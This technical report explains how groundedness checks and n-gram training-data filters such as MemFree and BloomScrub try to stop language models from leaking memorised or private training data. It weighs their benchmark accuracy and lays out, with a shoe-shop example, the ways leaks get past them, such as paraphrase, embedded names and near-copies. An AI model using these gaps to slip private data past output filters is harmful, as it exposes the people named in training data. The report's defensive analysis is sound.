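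In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability and write no text. Examples are Jev from TypeSafe, Clef from Cloudflare and Nimble from Bespoke Labs, which also made a later version of MiniCheck. Some have as many as 27 billion parameters, but they take little compute to run because they don't generate an explanation.

Developers can also combine checkers. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson built at the company Genstrata, breaks a claim into parts and runs two decision models on each part. It also runs a general-purpose model unless both decision models have high confidence that the source supports the claim, and it counts a contradiction only if two of the three models detect it. The two decision models, which are cheaper to run, settled 20% of the benchmark's claims without the general-purpose model and were right on 98.7% of those.

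More elaborate arrangements can reduce accuracy. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a small model got 186 of the 300 claims right in a single reading, but only 164 when it played several roles in a mock hearing.

### Accuracy on benchmarks

The main public benchmark for these checkers is LLM-AggreFact. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, it tests whether a model can identify which statements a document supports. It combines 11 datasets of human-labelled claims from news summaries, meeting summaries, answers to questions and other sources. The test set has 29,320 claims.

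Some of the datasets contain far more supported claims than unsupported ones, so plain accuracy would be misleading. In a sample that Do Rosario and Atef took from one of them, 41 of 45 claims were supported, and a checker that approved everything would have been right 91% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

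A checker that approves everything gets 50%, the same as random guessing. The headline figure is the plain average over the 11 datasets. These are some of the leading results in mid-November 2026, as Hobbs and Hinson report them, with three of the individual datasets:

| Checker | Average of 11 datasets | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | Expert questions (ExpertQA) | Reasoning steps (REVEAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
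| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 90.6% |
| Nimble v4 Max (27 billion parameters) | 79.5% | 67.6% | 60.4% | 89.0% |
| Clef (27 billion) | 79.0% | 67.3% | 59.0% | 89.6% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 67.2% | 59.9% | 90.9% |
| Nimble v4 (9 billion) | 77.8% | 67.8% | 60.1% | 88.6% |

The differences in the first column are too small to show which system is best. The 95% interval for GauntletScore's average, 78.5% to 80.5%, includes the scores of Nimble v4 Max and the other two closest systems.

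The type of material affects scores much more than the choice among these checkers. All five do well on REVEAL but score only about 10 points better than guessing on ExpertQA. An operator whose documents resemble ExpertQA should expect a much lower score than the headline figure. GauntletScore has a clear lead only on AggreFact-CNN, where it compares summaries of several sentences with full news articles. This may be because it checks the parts of a claim separately.

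Older small checkers can still come close to much larger models on some material. The next table gives macro-F1 scores from January 2026, as listed on the pages *Binary Fact-checking on MeetingBank*, *Binary Fact-checking on REVEAL* and *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum* on Wizwand, a site that collects published results. Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy both average a checker's performance on supported and unsupported claims, but they use different formulas, so these scores aren't comparable with the balanced accuracies above.

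| Checker | Meetings (MeetingBank) | Reasoning steps (REVEAL) | Interviews (MediaSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.6 | 93.7 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.4 |
| MiniCheck | 77.8 | 91.0 | 74.3 |
| AlignScore-large | 76.5 | 92.2 | 75.8 |

GPT-5 scores about 10 points higher than the small checkers on meetings but less than 3 points higher on REVEAL, where both small checkers beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

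A single score also does not show which mistakes a checker makes. The two decision models inside GauntletScore, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, so about a third of unsupported claims would get through. If the operator also applies the minimum rule, rejecting any response with a failed claim, and the errors are independent, a fully supported response of ten sentences has a 69% chance of rejection (1 − 0.89¹⁰). The minimum rule therefore needs a much more accurate checker than these models, or a lower threshold.

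Do Rosario and Atef compared a decision model, Jev, with a large judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on the same 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. They ran GPT-6 Astra at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims approved | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |

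The two models are statistically tied on balanced accuracy, but Jev approved many more unsupported claims. This matters more for a filter against leaks, because an approved leak reaches the user. Jev cost 187 times less, so an operator might reasonably accept its extra errors for a public help page but not for an assistant fine-tuned on patient records. The extra reasoning effort made little difference.

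All three scores are lower than the leaderboard's, partly because the sample is small (45 claims from each dataset) and comes from a different part of the benchmark. Each score has a margin of error of about ±5 points.

Sending only the claims on which Jev had low confidence to GPT-6 Astra gave 74.1% balanced accuracy for $2.92 per 1,000 claims, about a third of the cost of using GPT-6 Astra for everything. But the combination approved 19.2% of unsupported claims, more than GPT-6 Astra alone. Sending the same share of claims at random worked equally well, so Jev's confidence was of little use for finding its mistakes.

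More expensive judges are not always more accurate. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on understanding long documents, compared automatic judges of factual consistency with human labels. GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels on 90.8% of items at about 1.6 cents per question, and GPT-5.5 on 90.7% at about 3.2 cents. The annotators sometimes disagreed with each other, so even a perfect checker would not score 100% against their labels.

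These benchmarks test checkers on ordinary unsupported claims, most of which are errors or inventions. LLM-AggreFact has also been public for years, so the newer checkers may have been trained on some of its examples. Its scores are a guide to how well a checker compares text with a source, but a separate test is needed to measure how well the checker handles memorised material.

### Three commercial checks

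Microsoft, Amazon and Google each sell a groundedness check as a cloud service. The three return different results and accept different amounts of text:

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Grounded or ungrounded, with the unsupported passages | One grounding score for the response | One support score, with optional scores for each sentence |
| Threshold | No setting in the request | Set by the customer, from 0 to 0.99 | 0.6 by default, for citations |
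| Limit on sources | 55,000 characters | 100,000 characters | 200 passages of 10,000 characters |
| Limit on the response | 7,500 characters | 5,000 characters | 4,096 words and full stops |

Microsoft announced its groundedness detection in *Detect and Mitigate Ungrounded Model Outputs* (kenarcher, 2024), a post on its Azure blog. It fine-tuned a language model for entailment because asking a general-purpose model whether a response was grounded had missed too many unsupported claims. The customer sends the response and the sources, and specifies whether the material is medical or general and whether the task is summarisation or question answering. The service returns a true-or-false verdict, the ungrounded passages and the share of the text they make up.

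This verdict is better than an average score for stopping leaks, because in principle one unsupported sentence is enough to trigger it. A slower "reasoning" mode also explains each flag. According to the quick-start guide, this mode works only if customers connect their own copy of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. An optional feature rewrites ungrounded text to match the source.

The service entered public preview in March 2024, and Microsoft still listed groundedness as a preview feature in June 2026. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* explains that preview features have no service-level agreement and that the company doesn't recommend them for production. The check is designed for English. It has no effect on AI agents, even if a customer applies a set of safeguards that includes it to an agent. Microsoft also builds the check into the content filter for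 the models it hosts, but offers that version only in four regions and only for streamed responses (those that appear as the model writes them).

A bug in Microsoft's groundedness detection service shows why operators should test a check at the text lengths they will use. A customer reported in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* (J C, 2025) that the service correctly flagged an ungrounded text of 750 characters but passed one of 751, although the stated limit was 7,500. The service returned no error, so a leak in any response of more than about 120 words would have gone unnoticed. Microsoft's support staff confirmed the bug in April 2025 but gave no date for a fix.

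Amazon's contextual grounding check is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for models on the company's cloud. It gives each response a grounding score and a separate relevance score, which measures whether the response answers the user's question. The customer sets a threshold for each score. If both thresholds are 0.7, the service blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either, unless the customer asks only for a warning.

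The service can miss irrelevant passages when it scores relevance, because it examines a response in chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is. When the model streams its answer, the user may also see an irrelevant response before the service has marked it.

The check has two versions, Classic and Standard. Classic, the default, lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. Standard accepts reasoning and conversational replies, and it scores responses more consistently when they say the same thing in different words. Classic's strictness could help catch leaks, but Classic supports only English, French and Spanish, and AWS does not support it for conversational uses. Standard supports more languages but is available in fewer regions. AWS suggests a starting threshold of 0.7 for conversational uses of Standard.

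AWS said the check can detect and filter more than 75% of hallucinations, according to VentureBeat's *AWS makes Guardrails a standalone API as it updates Bedrock*. That figure means little unless we also know how many good responses the check blocks, because a filter that blocked every response would catch every hallucination.

Google's check grounding API returns an overall support score and a list of the passages that support each sentence. Scores for individual sentences came out of preview in April 2025. Google Cloud says the API responds in under half a second, which is fast enough to check every reply in a chat. The API is part of Agent Search, a product that has had four names since late 2024 and its current one since April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Search release notes*.

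The threshold, 0.6 by default, sets how strong a match must be before the service cites a passage in support of a sentence. A higher value gives fewer but stronger citations. The threshold does not block responses, so the developer has to write a rule that does. The rule can use the overall score, the lowest sentence score or the presence of any factual sentence without a citation. For the bank's assistant, either of the last two would probably stop the response containing Maria Keller's phone number, while a rule based on the overall score might not.

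## Which leaks a groundedness check catches and which it misses

A leaked detail was not in the input the model received. The documents an operator sends to a groundedness check normally come from that input, so they should not support the detail, and the check should flag it. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a response as a set of facts, K, and everything the evidence supports as a set, E. The response passes only if every fact in K is in E (K ⊆ E), whether or not the facts are true.

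Amazon launched its groundedness check in July 2024, and AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024) presented it as a way to filter out incorrect and irrelevant answers. Gupta (2024), an Amazon employee, demonstrated the check in *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*. Gupta gave it a passage from Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders and asked a model what the company was doing in quantum computing. The model replied with information about Amazon Braket, the company's quantum computing service, which the passage did not mention. The check gave the reply a grounding score of 0.01, below the threshold of 0.85, and blocked it. Gupta then put the whole letter into a RAG system, and the check let through an answer about generative AI but again blocked the one about quantum computing.

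Gupta calls the blocked answer a hallucination, but Amazon Braket is a real product that the model had presumably learnt about in training. Such general knowledge is not a leak, but a stranger's phone number from the training data would also be missing from the letter, so the check should block it too. The Braket answer was easy to catch because the letter did not cover the subject at all. A leak is harder to catch if it makes no claim, if there is no source to compare it with, if the source happens to support it, or if the checker overlooks it.

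### A support assistant's answer

Suppose a shoe shop fine-tunes an assistant on its old support tickets. A customer asks how to return a pair of boots with a split sole, and the RAG system retrieves the returns policy. The policy says that customers can return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery and that refunds go to the card used for the purchase. The assistant writes five sentences:

| Sentence | Origin | Verdict of the check | Leak? |
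|---|---|---|---|
| You can return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery. | Returns policy | Supported | No |
| Your money will find its way home to the card it came from. | Copied from an old ticket | Supported | Yes |
| Chin up, and give those tired feet a rest! | Copied from an old ticket | No claim, so skipped | Yes |
| Daniel Okafor of 14 Mill Lane had the same split sole in March. | Old ticket | Unsupported | Yes |
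| Your refund will arrive within three working days. | Invented | Unsupported | No |

The check catches only one of the three leaks, but it is the one that exposes a customer. The other two, both copied sentences, get through if the operator removes only the flagged sentences, but not if the operator blocks any response that contains one.

A model could realistically leak a name, as in the example. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports that fine-tuning a small Llama model on a limited set of pathology data lowered the total number of personal details it gave out but increased the number of names. Many of the details it gave out before fine-tuning were apparently plausible guesses.

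A groundedness check doesn't distinguish guessed details from memorised ones, so the operator can't count flags as leaks. It also flags some sentences that aren't wrong. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of RAG systems on Canadian case law, found that in every setup, the documents did not support at least 20% of the claims. The researchers inspected 25 of these unsupported claims from one system. About 60% were reasonable syntheses whose wording was too far from the source, and the rest were hallucinations.

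### Text without claims and chats without sources

The "Chin up" sentence in the shoe shop's answer passes because it has no facts to check. The same is true of most computer code and many poems and song lyrics. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines a verifiable claim as a specific factual one, such as a date, a name or a number. A loop in a program makes no such claim, so a check that skips sentences without claims would pass it even if the model had copied it from someone's private repository.

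This matters because many of the longest copied passages contain code. When Aerni and colleagues gave chatbots everyday prompts, six of the nine longest matches with web text contained code. A stricter check might flag these passages. The Classic version of Amazon's check, for instance, lowers the score for anything the source does not state. But it would presumably lower the score for original code too, so it could not distinguish copied code from new code.

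A groundedness check may or may not catch leaked fiction. A sentence in a novel usually states something about a character, and a check that takes the statement literally should find no support for it in a source document such as a returns policy. But the main benchmark for these checkers draws largely on news, meetings and answers to questions, so its scores are a poor guide to how they handle a chapter recited from a novel.

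However, a groundedness check can't run in most conversations where a chatbot might recite a chapter. AWS says its check needs a source and is meant for summarising, paraphrasing and answering questions, but a user who asks a general chatbot to continue a novel supplies no documents. Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from three commercial models in this sort of conversation.

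An operator could use the user's prompt as the source, but then the check would reject every fact the user had not supplied, and the chatbot could no longer answer general questions. In practice, this limits the check to systems that work from documents, where retrieval may already have reduced leaks.

### Leaks that the source supports

The sentence about money finding its way home passes because entailment depends on meaning. In the notation above, K contains the facts in a response but not its wording. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) instructs its automatic judge to decide whether the document states or directly implies every fact in a sentence, and to ignore how well the sentence is written.

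The check also passes text that the source contains word for word. This is the right result for text copied from the input, but only if the operator gives the check the same documents the model received. Suppose the shoe shop compares each answer with its whole ticket archive instead of the retrieved policy. The archive mentions Daniel Okafor's split sole, so the sentence with his address would count as supported.

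Private details in a retrieved document need a different filter from the groundedness check. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one for sensitive information. According to AWS, this filter does not examine text labelled as a grounding source unless the developer adds a second label, but it can still examine the response.

*Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024) gives the most direct evidence on how often the supplied documents and the training data support the same sentence. The study used four families of open models (Pythia, Falcon, MPT and Silo) and three sets of questions that call for long answers. For ASQA, a retriever supplied three paragraphs from Wikipedia. For the other two sets, the models received the documents that contained the answer.

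Stolfo then tested every sentence of every answer in two ways:

1. The entailment model TRUE checked whether any of the supplied documents supported the sentence.
2. A search over the pre-training data found the five passages closest in meaning to the sentence, and TRUE checked whether any of those supported it.

For Pythia 12B on ASQA, at least one of the two sources supported about 44% of sentences, and both supported roughly a quarter. Stolfo also reports that the pre-training data supported 34% of this model's sentences. If the figures cover the same sentences, the remaining shares follow by subtraction:

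| | Supported by the pre-training data | Not supported by the pre-training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the supplied documents** | about 25% | about 10% |
| **Not supported by the supplied documents** | about 9% | about 56% |

A groundedness check would flag the sentences in the bottom row, which include only about a quarter of those that the pre-training data supported (9 of 34). Most flags would be for sentences that the pre-training data didn't support, since the 9% makes up about one in seven flagged sentences.

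Stolfo tested whether the sources supported a sentence, not whether the model had copied it, so these figures are not leak rates. Many sentences that both sources support state common knowledge, such as the names of the rivers in the Garden of Eden. A sentence that only the pre-training data supports may not be a leak either. In one example, the model gave 2026 as the completion date of the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona. The date was in the pre-training data but not in the retrieved paragraphs.

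The measurements are also approximate. Stolfo and four collaborators reviewed 100 cases and agreed with TRUE's verdicts in 82% of them. The search could miss a supporting passage, and the test checked each sentence against one passage at a time, so it rejected sentences that combined facts from two. For Falcon and MPT, Stolfo searched a public web collection that only partly matches their training data. Still, missed passages probably do not explain most of the unsupported sentences, because 40 of the 50 that Stolfo inspected were factually wrong.

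Larger models produced a smaller share of unsupported output. About 25% of Falcon 180B's output that contained a correct answer had no support in either source, compared with nearly half of Pythia 12B's. Models trained to follow instructions also produced a larger share of supported sentences than their base versions. These models are several years old, so current ones may produce a different mix.

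When the retrieved passages and the model's memory both support a sentence, a groundedness check can't show which one the model used. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this by replacing a value in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while a model that gave the original value had used its memory. The paper tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions from ASQA.

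The share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% in the largest, and was 15.7% in Llama. In the largest Qwen model, the share was 8.5% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The models therefore followed the passages most of the time, even when the passages were wrong. With unedited passages, an answer from memory would usually agree with the source, so a groundedness check would usually not flag it.

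Citations also don't show whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages was more informative, but at best 45% of the answers it flagged came from memory. The comparison partly detected what the model already knew, and models often follow the passages even when they know the answer. *LMLineage* (2026) traces each sentence back to parts of the input without access to the model, and adjusts its confidence for what the model may already have known.

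### Short details in supported sentences

The sentence about Daniel Okafor is easy to catch because nothing in it comes from the policy. Suppose the assistant had instead written "Return unworn shoes within 30 days, marked for the attention of Priya Nair", taking the name of a former employee from an old ticket. The unsupported name should be enough to fail the sentence, but a checker can miss it because the rest matches the policy.

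Abbas and colleagues tested this by removing a date from every passage, so an answer containing that date came from the model's memory. They measured how well an entailment model's scores separated these answers from those based on the passages, using AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen2.5 7B, comparing each answer with the passage it cited gave an AUROC of 0.53, statistically indistinguishable from chance. The average entailment score was higher for answers whose date was missing from the passages (0.33) than for the others (0.21). Three other entailment models did no better.

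Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models answering from memory and citing a passage that agrees with the answer. That makes sense for ordinary retrieval, but in the experiment the cited passages contradicted the answers. A simpler explanation is that the checkers overlooked the wrong date in an otherwise matching sentence. The result comes from only 35 answers from memory, and the low averages suggest that these checkers would also have rejected many good answers. Even so, checkers might miss a leaked phone number or house number in the same way, since it is the same kind of detail as a date.

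Large judges miss details too. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four of them could list every unsupported detail in a set of summaries. The researchers had marked more than 2,100 errors in about 1,400 summaries. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. Earlier human annotators had also missed errors in 128 of 500 summaries that they had passed as fully supported.

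When the researchers asked only whether a summary was consistent with its source, the judges raised fewer false alarms but missed more faulty summaries than when they had to list each error. An operator who mainly wants to stop leaks should therefore ask for a list of errors and block the response if the judge finds any.

### Judges that already know the fact

Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 missed errors for each of four judges. For all four, the most common type was a correct fact that was not in the source. In one error that the judges missed, the source said that a Japanese spacecraft had landed on an asteroid, and the summary added the asteroid's name, Ryugu.

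The researchers suspected that the judges accepted these details because they had already learned them. They first estimated the probability the model assigned to each detail being true, and most of the estimates were close to 1. They then replaced the true details with false ones of the same kind, such as a different British city for the location of a protest. The judges caught 88.1% of the false versions. They had missed the true version in every case, so repeating the check on the unchanged details might have caught some of them, but probably not as many.

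This is a serious weakness in a filter against leaks because leaked text is often true, but it mainly affects public facts. A judge that wasn't trained on Daniel Okafor's address must look for it in the source, while one trained on the same tickets might recognise the address and accept it. The shoe shop should therefore not use its fine-tuned assistant to check its own answers, although no experiment has tested this arrangement.

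Lee, Hwang and colleagues found the same interference in a related task (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026). They asked thirteen judges to grade answers against a reference answer, which was sometimes deliberately false. The judges had to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference, even when the reference was false. The table gives the accuracy of four judges on science questions, with false references drawn at random from other questions of the same type.

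| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The effect was strongest for well-known people and for facts that never change, and usually weaker when the false reference was plausible. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference helped only partly, narrowing its gap on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step widened the gap to 66.2.

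This is limited evidence about missed leaks because the judges' main mistake was to reject answers that matched the false reference. In a groundedness check, that would be a false positive, where the check flags an answer the source supports. A missed leak requires the opposite mistake, accepting a true statement that the source does not support, which Peisakhovsky and colleagues observed.

Newer judges may have largely overcome the problem. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of Lee and colleagues' tests with false references. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator who had found 46 unsupported claims. Gemini 3 Flash missed none and GPT-5.2 missed one. But the sample was small, and the result does not show how many of the claims were true additions like the Ryugu example.

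*Task Matters* (2025) is less optimistic. It found that GPT-4o favoured its own knowledge when grading, and it suggests that stronger models could be worse. The evidence for that is how GPT-5.2 handled conflicts between documents and memory in other tasks, so the direct tests of newer judges seem more relevant. Strict instructions may also help, such as those in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, which tell the judge to reject any added detail, even a plausible one.

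### When the training data is the reference

A groundedness check can catch leaks only if its reference documents differ from the training data. Some researchers have deliberately used training data as the reference, and a higher score then means the model reproduces more of it.

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, call a text grounded in a collection if it is an exact quotation from it. They wanted models to make fewer things up by quoting more of the reliable text they had memorised, such as Wikipedia. Their measure, the QUIP-Score, is the share of a response's 25-character strings that also occur in the collection:

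QUIP(Y; C) = (25-character strings in Y that occur in C) / (all 25-character strings in Y)

Y is the response and C is the collection. Twenty-five characters is about five words. Real Wikipedia pages score 99.9% against Wikipedia, and random documents from a broader collection score about 17%.

The researchers added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and gave the models no documents, so any quotation had to come from the weights. With that phrase, ChatGPT's score rose from 32.8% to 34.3% on one set of questions and from 24.1% to 26.5% on another. Across all the models and question sets, the best phrase raised scores by a relative 5% to 105%, and the effect grew with model size. Prompts that told ChatGPT to avoid Wikipedia left the score unchanged or lowered it. Whereas the "according to" phrases encouraged quotation, Aerni and colleagues reduced overlap by telling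 chatbots not to reproduce existing text.

Responses that quoted more tended to be more accurate. In a manual check of 50 responses from each quarter of the scale, 20% of those with the lowest scores contained hallucinations, compared with 6% of those with the highest.

Training has a much larger effect than prompting. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called Quote-Tuning. The model writes several responses to each question, a program ranks them by QUIP-Score, and further training makes the model favour responses that quote more. The program pairs responses of similar length so that the model does not just learn to write longer or shorter ones.

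Llama 2 7B Chat's score on questions rose from 34.9% to 54.5%, and from 26.8% to 41.4% on questions from a source not used in the training. When the base version of the model continued Wikipedia passages, its score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. The chat model also gave more truthful answers on a separate test and lost less than two points on general benchmarks, so its tendency to recite could grow considerably without much change in the scores that developers usually watch.

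Neither study shows that models began to recite whole pages. The QUIP-Score gives many five-word matches the same credit as one long passage, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They used Wikipedia because it is public and low-risk, and they warn that someone could use similar training to extract private information. The same could happen by accident. If the shoe shop used its old tickets as the reference and trained the assistant to score well against them, the training would reward the assistant for repeating what customers had written.

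### Leakage before and after filtering

No published study seems to have counted leaks in a model's responses before and after a groundedness filter. *ISACL* (2025) describes a detector for copyrighted training data, but the detector examines the model's internal state before the model generates any text and does not compare the response with documents.

The existing results can't simply be combined to estimate how many leaks a groundedness check catches. The two decision models in GauntletScore each caught about 67% of unsupported claims on the main benchmark, but those claims were mostly errors and inventions rather than leaks. A leaked phone number in its own sentence may be easier to catch than those claims, and a leaked surname in an otherwise supported sentence may be harder.

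Adding a filter to Khaderi and colleagues' Enron conversations would not settle the question either, because the retrieved passages had so little to do with the prompts. A groundedness check would probably reject nearly everything the models wrote, including the leaks, and so would appear to catch leaks almost perfectly. A fair test needs an assistant that usually answers from its documents and occasionally leaks. Researchers would have to know what was in its fine-tuning data, give the check exactly the documents the assistant received, and count the missed leaks separately for whole sentences, embedded details and copied wording. They would also have to report how many harmless answers the filter blocked.

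## Filters that compare a response with the training data

A training-data match filter looks for copied wording, so it can catch sentences and code that a groundedness check passes. It needs no source documents, so it can also run in an ordinary chat where a user asks for a chapter of a novel. But whoever runs the filter needs a copy of the text to compare against, and usually only a model's developer has its pre-training data. Other companies can instead index a collection of protected works or, if they have fine-tuned a model, their own fine-tuning data.

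### Exact matching during generation

The simplest filter checks a finished response against the training data and runs the model again if it finds a match. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) calls this retroactive censoring and describes two weaknesses. If the model gives a memorised passage a probability close to 1, new attempts keep producing the same passage and the user gets no answer. If the filter searches only for the response as a whole, it lets through a response that starts with memorised text and then departs from it.

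Their alternative, MemFree decoding, checks the text as the model produces it. It uses 10-grams, or runs of ten consecutive tokens, and repeats four steps:

1. The model computes the probability of every possible next token, and the decoding rule proposes one.
2. The program joins the proposed token to the nine tokens before it and looks up the resulting 10-gram in a store of 10-grams from the training data.
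3. If the 10-gram is in the store, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the decoding rule proposes another.
4. When a token passes, the program adds it to the text and starts again.

The shoe shop's assistant copied the sentence "Your money will find its way home to the card it came from" from an old ticket. If each word is one token, the first nine words pass, but the tenth, "card", would complete a 10-gram from the ticket. The program therefore rejects "card", and the model might write "account" instead.

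Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo models, using passages that Carlini and colleagues had selected from the Pile. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced more than 12,000 of the passages exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, and the researchers had left such rare sequences out of the filter's store to save space.

Most of the 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes, but in about one output in eight the program rejected more than 50 proposed tokens, and in one case it rejected 1,111. All the prompts came from the training data, so ordinary use should cause far fewer rejections. One processor core can do 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

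### The Bloom filter

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text at every token would be too slow, so MemFree stores its 10-grams in a Bloom filter. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set that can be used only to check whether an item is in the set.

A Bloom filter represents a set of items as a row of m bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program applies k hash functions to it. Each function converts the item into a position that is effectively random but always the same for that item, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an item, the program computes its k positions again and checks the bits there. If any of them is 0, the item is definitely not in the set. If all of them are 1, the item is probably in the set, but other items may have set those bits.

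A Bloom filter therefore never misses an item that someone added, but it sometimes reports one that nobody did. The rate of these false hits follows from the number of stored items, n. Adding n items sets a bit kn times, so the chance that a particular bit is still 0 is about e^(−kn/m). The chance that it is 1 is one minus this, and a false hit requires all k bits to be 1:

false-positive rate = (1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ

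With 10 bits per item (m/n = 10) and 7 hash functions, the false positive rate is (1 − e^(−0.7))⁷, or about 0.8%. A response of 200 tokens needs about 200 lookups, which gives 1.6 false hits on average. The chance of at least one false hit is about 81%.

False hits hardly matter in MemFree, where each one only replaces a token with the next best. But a filter that blocked the whole response after any hit would reject four out of five harmless responses of this length, so it would need more bits per item. With 20 bits per item and 14 hash functions, the false-hit rate falls to about 0.007%, or one false hit in about 75 responses.

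Ippolito and colleagues accepted a false positive rate of about 1% and used 7 hash functions. Their filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, and storing every 10-gram in the Pile would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Those sizes correspond to about 1.3 billion and 34 billion 10-grams under the usual sizing formula. The stricter setting of 20 bits per item would roughly double the size, to about 85 gigabytes for the full set.

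Adding bits to the filter does not stop it from blocking harmless text that really is in the training data. To measure how common this is, the researchers looked up the reference answers of standard benchmarks in their filter. In a collection of US bill summaries, 88.6% contained at least one blocked 10-gram, often part of the name of a law. False hits explain other cases. In a set of restaurant descriptions, 88.9% contained a blocked 10-gram, although the filter blocked only 1.0% of all the 10-grams, which is about the expected rate of false hits.

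The filter works less well in other languages because GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English. It splits words in other languages into more tokens, so ten tokens may cover only two or three words. In a Russian benchmark, the filter blocked 42.9% of the 10-grams. A developer could leave out sources that a model may freely quote, such as laws and Wikipedia, or use longer sequences, though these would also let longer copies through.

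### Why exact matching gives a false sense of privacy

In the shoe shop's sentence, MemFree replaces "card" with "account". The model can then continue with "it came from", because every 10-gram that includes these words now also includes "account", a word that is not in the ticket. The sentence passes the filter, but a reader would still recognise it. In general, changing one token in every ten is enough to pass the filter.

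Ippolito and colleagues found that models made small changes to memorised text without being instructed to. When the filter blocked the exact continuation, the model often produced a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and", and then returned to the original text. The researchers measured similarity with BLEU, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the short runs of words they share, and counted anything above 0.75 as a near-copy. With MemFree on, the average score stayed at about 0.6 for every size of model. This was clearly lower than without the filter for the larger models, but not far below the cut-off, and the researchers also recognised memorised text in some outputs that scored below 0.75.

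Near-copies were common even when no filter was in use. Counting them along with exact copies as much as doubled the number of memorised passages, so a filter that catches only exact copies could miss up to half of them.

The researchers found the same problem in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a filter that blocks copied public code. The filter blocked a well-known function when the model copied it exactly but missed it when the model changed the names or layout. Copilot also produced near-copies of widely duplicated text that differed from the original only in capitalization, small errors or spacing.

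Ippolito and colleagues did a similar test on GPT-3, which had no filter comparing its output with the training data. Given the openings of 42 open-source licences, one version produced near-copies of the next part for 30 of them. When the researchers changed only the formatting of the openings, it still produced near-copies for up to 25, now in the new formatting. A filter that looks for exact matches would have missed these copies unless its developer had anticipated that format. The researchers argue that no developer can anticipate every format and that the task will get harder as models improve.

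A filter that blocks stored 10-grams protects privacy less well than copyright. A paraphrased chapter is at least a different text, but revealing a stranger's phone number does the same harm in any sentence. The number is also shorter than ten tokens, so a model can put it in a new sentence without completing any stored 10-gram. Tests that use n-grams to decide whether a text belongs to a dataset have the same weakness.

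Exact matching is still useful because it removes the long word-for-word copies that are easiest to prove. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on preventing copyright infringement, similarly describes MemFree as effective at preventing exact repetition, though paraphrases and minor edits may get past it.

### Rewriting long quotations

One way to address these weaknesses is to let the model finish and then rewrite any text it copied. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called BloomScrub, which finds copied text using a Bloom filter of every 25-character string in a protected collection, ignoring differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters. The program looks up each 25-character string in the response and merges overlapping hits, so 26 hits in a row make one quotation of 50 characters. A false hit by itself therefore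 cannot produce a long quotation.

If the longest quotation reaches a set limit, a second language model rewrites the response using a list of the copied strings. The program then checks the new version and repeats the process a limited number of times. If a long quotation remains, the system can refuse to answer. Because a Bloom filter never misses a stored string, refusing in these cases guarantees that no exact quotation above the limit reaches the user.

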